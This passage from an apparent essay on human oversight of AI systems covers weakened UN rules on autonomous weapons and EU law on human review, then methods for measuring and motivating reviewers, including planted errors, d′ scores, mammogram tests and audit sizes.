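The group finished its work in September 2026. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also draws on the Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The review requirement came closest to addressing the problem the Israeli officers described. It would have given critics a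 standard to hold armies to, though it would not have specified how long a review must take. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report significantly watered down, though a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

Those states tried again at a conference in Geneva in November, where Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating an agreement that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference ended on November 21 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

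Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result, but the account of the outcome matches ABC's.

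The United States and Russia argue that existing international law is enough. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2025) affirms that this law applies, and it already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions. But the IDF says that it follows international law and that its analysts verify every target, and outsiders have no agreed standard for how much checking counts as verification. More specific rules would help only if someone could check whether armies followed them.

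### The power to override under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act would not have applied to military targeting in Gaza, because it exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules for civilian systems are more specific than the UN drafts. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard or reverse its recommendation in any particular case. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", a term the Act itself uses.

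The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

If a European employer penalises reviewers for every override, the developer may still have complied in full with Article 14, because the override button exists and works. The employer's duties come mainly from Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who loses a bonus for each override can technically override the system but arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires.

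The Act contains no explicit rule on performance targets, so an employer could dispute this. It might reply that it penalises only bad overrides. That would be a good defence if it had checked the overrides against something other than the machine's output, but not if it had counted every disagreement as an error. Gaube and colleagues hold that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Penalising overseers for intervening undermines that control, even if they are well trained.

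Awareness of automation bias alone is weak protection against it. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, explaining the errors beforehand reduced one kind but not the other. An employer could also train people about automation bias every year and still reward those who show the most of it.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

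The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance from 2018, which says that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A lender had rejected a loan applicant after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In almost all cases, the lender refused applicants with an insufficient score. If only the lender's final step had counted as a decision, the applicant could have been left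 with no way to get an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

Under this reasoning, the test is how people use a score, not whether a person is involved in the process. In a case like naviHealth's, if a European insurer told its staff to keep within 1% of an algorithm's forecast, it would have trouble arguing that it did not draw strongly on the forecast.

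It also gives agreement scores an awkward double meaning. If a bank's software recommends refusing 1,000 loan applications and staff overturn five, they agree with it 99.5% of the time. The bank may cite this figure to show that its software is accurate, while an applicant's lawyer may cite it to show that the software makes the decisions. Neither can prove the point from the figure alone. But if the bank cuts staff bonuses for each override, the lawyer has the better explanation.

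In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how Uber had dismissed drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

Article 22 does not guarantee that reviewers keep their jobs. A company with a valid exception can automate the decision openly and bring in a person only when somebody objects, which few people will do, as appeals in the earlier cases show. The law makes it riskier to pretend that a person decides, and for some companies the cheapest response will be to remove the reviewers.

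### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm, though legal scholars and technologists often treat weak oversight as a reason to strengthen them. Green examined 41 policies and found that they restrict fully automated decisions, insist that staff may depart from the algorithm, or require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of these assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green reads the experimental evidence as showing that they mostly can't.

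If that is right, a rule requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe. An agency that could not have defended letting an algorithm decide can adopt the algorithm by promising that an official will check each case. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Lavender would fit this pattern if the officers told the truth, since the IDF answers criticism by pointing to a rule requiring analysts to examine every target.

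Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, rather than just promise that a person will be in the loop. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency should go ahead only with democratic approval.

Relins and Birks reach a similar conclusion about police use of language models. They think human-in-the-loop oversight depends on assumptions that don't hold for general-purpose AI, and that safety, once part of building a tool, has become an optional extra. They recommend that police forces stop using such models in operations until there is adequate evidence, and that an independent national body produce that evidence.

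People do sometimes perform the role, which is one answer to Green. German radiologists found 20 cancers in mammograms that software had tagged as normal, although it took them a great many hours. Michigan's benefit fraud findings were wrong far less often when a person had reviewed them, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. Green's evidence is strongest against asking people to catch every kind of mistake when most outputs are correct. It applies less to reviewers who have a fact that the system lacks and enough time to use it.

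Another answer, from Gaube and colleagues, is to divide oversight among several people. In their framework, someone checks individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns of failure over days or weeks, and compliance officers enforce the rules, so a caseworker who misses a mistake is not the last safeguard. This meets part of Green's objection, but an organisation can also fill all three layers with people who have no power to stop the system, and three such layers would look even more reassuring than one.

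If lawmakers repealed oversight rules because reviewers perform badly, agencies might keep the algorithms and drop the reviewers. Green's proposal avoids this only if the demand for evidence comes first and can block a system. Under those conditions, Green and many defenders of human review want much the same thing, namely proof that reviewers can do the job before anybody relies on them.

Armies would be the hardest organisations to hold to such a standard, because they keep their tests secret. The public knows of Lavender's reported 90% accuracy only because intelligence officers talked to a journalist roughly six months into the war.

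## Measuring reviewers by the errors they catch

An organisation can test its reviewers by giving them cases whose right answers it already knows. Airports test baggage screeners this way during their normal work, and Britain's breast screening programme tests the people who read its mammograms.

Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each check 10,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 4% of the time. Anna, the reviewer from the earlier examples, catches 40% of the mistakes and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs. Ben catches 10% of the mistakes and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs.

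| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong overrides | 96 | 192 |
| Mistakes after review | 336 | 552 |
| Agreement with the AI | 97.4% | 97.7% |

Ben has the higher agreement score, but more mistakes remain after his review than the 400 the AI made alone. By the break-even rule, Ben would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 17% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Anna.

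### Separating skill from caution

A catch rate can mislead too, since a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every mistake. Signal detection theory deals with this by measuring reviewers' ability to tell mistakes from correct outputs separately from their willingness to object.

The theory assumes that each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Mistakes look more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer therefore has to choose how suspicious an output must look before they object. The measure of skill, called sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average mistake and the average correct output, in standard deviations. (Doctors use "sensitivity" differently, for the share of cancers found.) The formula is

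d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The middle, 50%, is 0, and 1% is −2.33. Anna's d′ is −0.25 − (−2.33), or about 2.1. Ben's is −1.28 − (−2.05), or about 0.8. Somebody who objects at random scores 0.

Anna could keep the same d′ and still get very different results by being more or less willing to object:

| False-override rate | Catch rate | Mistakes after review | Agreement with the AI |
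|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 21% | 335 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 40% | 336 | 97.4% |
| 5% | 67% | 614 | 92.5% |

A manager who penalised overrides might push Anna from the middle row to the top one. Her agreement score would rise and the total number of mistakes would barely change, but she would miss 316 of the AI's mistakes instead of 240. The d′ score doesn't show which row is best, because that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It also assumes two bell curves of equal width, which may not fit real cases, so an organisation should also look at both underlying rates.

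### Fictional threats at the airport

Baggage screeners decide within seconds whether an X-ray image might show a prohibited item, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could run for years without learning which screeners would miss one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a pre-recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it.

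Screeners spotted 88% of these fictional threats at the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, European rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. This score has consequences, as Cognizant's did, but the airport knows the threat is in the image because its own software put it there.

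The fictional threats also give screeners practice at finding something. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They also raised fewer false alarms and were quicker to decide that an image was clear. *XRIndex*, which introduces a short test for choosing screeners, notes that the rarity of targets seems to affect people's willingness to flag an image but not their ability to tell targets from harmless items (d′). Eye-tracking shows that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, so less willingness to flag may not be the only reason they miss more.

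Planting errors can inflate a reviewer's catch rate. Suppose an AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and its owner plants errors in another 2%. The reviewer now sees about five times as many errors and will probably catch a larger share of them. This helps while the planting continues, but the catch rate may fall once it stops.

Fictional threats can also look fake. Riz à Porta's team had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. If screeners had caught every unrealistic threat, they would have needed to catch only 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. Screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with the threat inside a bag. Airports could therefore improve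 the test a great deal by putting more of the threats in bags.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on it also do better on a separate certification test. However, the hit rate ignores false alarms, and a screener who sent every bag for a search would score 100%, so an airport also needs to count unnecessary searches.

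### Mammograms with known outcomes

Everyone who reads screening mammograms in Britain must take part in PERFORMS, as Chen, James and colleagues explain in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023). Twice a year they get 60 cases, many of them difficult. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and the normal mammograms come only from women who were still clear three years later.

Real screening gives much slower feedback. *Look how far we have come*, an article about training mammogram readers, reports that the cancer rate in rich countries is about 8 to 15 per 1,000 women screened and that audits can take several years to collect enough data to judge a reader. Interval cancers also take years to appear.

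Results on the test predict real performance only weakly. Among 452 readers in England, those who found more cancers in PERFORMS tended to find more in real screening, but the correlation was 0.18. Readers with unusually poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the rest. Chance affects how many cancers each reader sees, which weakens the correlation. Even so, a bad result is better treated as a reason to look into someone's work than as proof of incompetence.

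The test also differs from everyday work. The same readers recalled 37% of the cases in PERFORMS and about 5% of women in real screening. They knew that the test contained many cancers and that recalling a case would not frighten anybody. Dutch researchers who developed a similar test told AuntMinnieEurope that a realistic set would need thousands of cases (*Self-tested QA could become routine for Dutch breast imagers*). They did not expect to set a pass mark soon, because they didn't know how well the test reflected real screening.

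PERFORMS can help readers improve as well as grade them. In 2021 its organisers offered an optional set of cases on features that do not need a recall, because false alarms were increasing. Chen and colleagues report that readers who took it recalled fewer cases in the next regular round, but there was no comparison group, so something else could have caused the fall.

An error-based test can also compare people with an AI on equal terms. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023) reports that 552 readers and a commercial AI from Lunit assessed the same 120 PERFORMS cases. The readers found 90% of the cancers on average and correctly cleared 76% of the breasts without cancer. The AI's figures were 91% and 77%.

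According to Radiology Business, the researchers chose the AI's thresholds for those figures to match the average reader. When they set the AI to clear as many healthy breasts as people did, it found 91% of the cancers, and when they set it to find as many cancers as people did, it cleared 77% of the healthy breasts. This is a sensible way to compare skill because it holds willingness to flag constant. But the developer recommends a threshold more than three times as high, so the figures don't show how the AI would perform in recommended use, where it would recall fewer women and could miss more cancers.

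A larger comparison favoured the AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used 600 PERFORMS cases and results from 1,258 readers. At the developer's recommended threshold, the AI found 88.7% of the breasts with cancer and the average reader found 87.5%, which was not a significant difference. But the AI correctly cleared 87.4% of the other breasts, compared with 79.2% for the readers. Lunit funded the study but had no part in producing it.

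Taib's team also checked whether the AI and the readers had marked the right spot. Marking a harmless shadow in a breast that has a tumour elsewhere leads to a correct recall, even though the tumour was missed. When only correctly located cancers counted, the readers' figure fell to 83.2% and the AI's to 87.5%. Other organisations could similarly ask reviewers to say what is wrong with a planted error, so that lucky objections don't count.

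These comparisons put one person against the AI, so they do not show how many cancers the two would find together.

### How many known errors a test needs

Suppose an organisation wants to know Anna's catch rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is around 40%, the number of errors it needs is

1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92

To find 92 errors in ordinary work, it has to verify a random sample of cases, most of which the AI got right:

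| AI error rate | Cases to verify |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% | 18,400 |

At ten minutes each, 18,400 cases would take more than 3,000 hours. The margin of error would still be wide, since a result of 40% could mean a true rate anywhere from 30% to 50%. Halving that margin would take four times as many cases.

If the organisation plants errors, it needs only the 92 cases that contain one. If Anna reviews 200 cases a day and 2% of them contain a planted error, she will have seen 92 such cases after 23 working days.

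*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) suggests two ways to create test cases with known errors. An organisation can alter the AI's output before the reviewer sees it, or reuse real mistakes that people corrected in the past. Altered outputs are easy to produce but may look artificial. Past mistakes look natural, but somebody had to notice them first, so a test built from them will leave out the kind that everyone overlooks.

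Planting errors in live work also means that if a pharmacist approves a planted overdose, the system has to stop it before a patient receives it. The method needs a clear right answer, so it works for faulty doses but not for borderline jokes about a religion.

### Recording a judgement first

A reviewer who writes down an opinion before seeing the AI's answer cannot have copied that answer. The organisation also gets two independent opinions, so it can see how often the AI changes the reviewer's mind and whether those changes are for the better.

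Many systems show reviewers the AI's judgment before they record their own. In Catalonia, officials assessing whether prisoners will reoffend see a rating from software called RisCanvi, then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to research cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Because the officials don't record their own view first, nobody can tell how often they would have reached the same rating unaided.

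Agudo's team ran two experiments modelled on this process. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong about the last one. People judged less accurately if they saw the wrong assessment before giving their own. This is partly due to the design, since advice cannot change a judgement already recorded. Whether people stick to a good judgement after seeing bad advice matters more in practice. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on choosing ingredients, in which people who decided first followed wrong advice less often but still showed some automation bias.

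Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people too stubborn. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional decision first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, calls the evidence for deciding first preliminary.

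In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy differed little whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they did. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

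The clinicians also influenced the AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports on a sample of 58 cases from the trial. Although the AI was instructed to reason independently, its diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI as well.

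### Checking agreements and auditing after a cut

If a second person checks only the overrides, as in Utah, nobody will find the mistakes that the first reviewer accepted. Checking some of the agreements too can take surprisingly little work. In 10,000 cases, Anna overrides 256 outputs and accepts 9,744. If a careful colleague verifies all 256 overrides and a random 1,000 of the accepted outputs, the colleague will confirm that 160 overrides were right and find about 25 mistakes among the 1,000. Scaled up to all 9,744 accepted outputs, that means Anna missed about 240 mistakes, so her catch rate is about 160 out of 400, or 40%.

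That estimate could vary by chance from about 33% to 51%. This is close to the ten-point margin, but the colleague has verified only 1,256 cases instead of 2,300. The method works less well when the AI is rarely wrong. At an error rate of 0.5%, the 1,000 accepted outputs would contain about three mistakes, too few for a useful estimate.

The same arithmetic applies after an organisation ends routine review. It can no longer plant errors for reviewers to catch, but it still needs to know whether the AI is getting worse. Yan Chen, who led the 2023 comparison of AI and mammogram readers, told RSNA that an AI's performance can drift over time and that clinics must keep monitoring it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a clinical safety officer could do this monitoring in a hospital.

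Small audits may reveal a problem too late. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and people audit a random 2%, or 200. If 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, they will find about one mistake a month. If the error rate then doubles, they will find about two, an increase too small to stand out. After a year they will have found about 24 mistakes instead of 12, which is a clear warning, but by then the AI will have made about 600 extra mistakes. If they audited 3,000 decisions a month, they would find about 30 mistakes a month instead of 15 and could see the change within weeks.

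An organisation could set these numbers before it cuts human review, and decide which audit result would lead it to bring the reviewers back. It also needs people who can still do the reviewing. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Prasanna Tambe, who studies AI at the school, suggests periodically taking the AI away so that people keep their skills.

### The rising price of vigilance

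Reviewers also need a reason to keep looking for mistakes they rarely find. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, also at Wharton, have shown in theory that giving them one gets more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. If the AI is nearly always right, the final answer will almost certainly be right even if the reviewer doesn't check it, so paying for correct answers gives them little reason to check.

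Suppose a careful check costs Anna effort that she values at 50 cents and gives her a 40% chance of catching a mistake if there is one. Her employer pays a bonus for every correct final answer. Leaving wrong overrides aside, checking is worth her while only if

bonus × 0.4 × AI error rate ≥ $0.50

If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $31.25. At an error rate of 0.5%, it has to be $250, and the employer would owe it on almost every case. No employer would pay that, so if Anna cares only about money, she will stop checking.

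Yin and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the cost of keeping people attentive grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the AI's error rate, even if the employer only spot-checks a random selection. More complicated bonus schemes may be cheaper, but their cost still rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This also applies to paying reviewers for agreeing with each other.

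The proposed solution is to pay reviewers for catching planted errors. If 2% of cases contain a planted error and Anna earns $62.50 for each one she catches, a careful check earns her an average of 2% × 40% × $62.50, or 50 cents, which is the least that makes checking worthwhile. That amount stays the same however reliable the AI becomes. The employer also has to pay for making the planted errors.

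The theory assumes that reviewers respond only to incentives and know how often the AI is wrong. Yin and colleagues simulated the reviewers in their experiments. Real reviewers may check carefully out of professional pride or fear of harming somebody, although Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention. They may also misjudge the AI, as Skitka's students did. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) extends the theory to workers who make this mistake.

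If the theory is right, it can make financial sense for a company to remove reviewers who could still catch expensive mistakes, because keeping them attentive would cost more than the mistakes. Bastani and Cachon note that the company might instead delay adopting a better AI, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. It could make any of these decisions without using a consistency metric.

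A company can keep reviewers more cheaply if it knows where its AI tends to fail. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 cases, all of them among 1,000 cases of a recognisable kind, such as prescriptions for people with kidney disease. The AI is wrong in 5% of those 1,000 cases, so Anna does more good than harm by reviewing them, and the bonus that makes checking worthwhile falls from $250 to $25. In Wharton's discussion, Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment with Agarwal, similarly suggests automating the decisions in which the AI is highly confident and giving people the harder ones. The company would still have to audit a random sample of the other 9,000 cases, because an update could change where the AI makes its mistakes.
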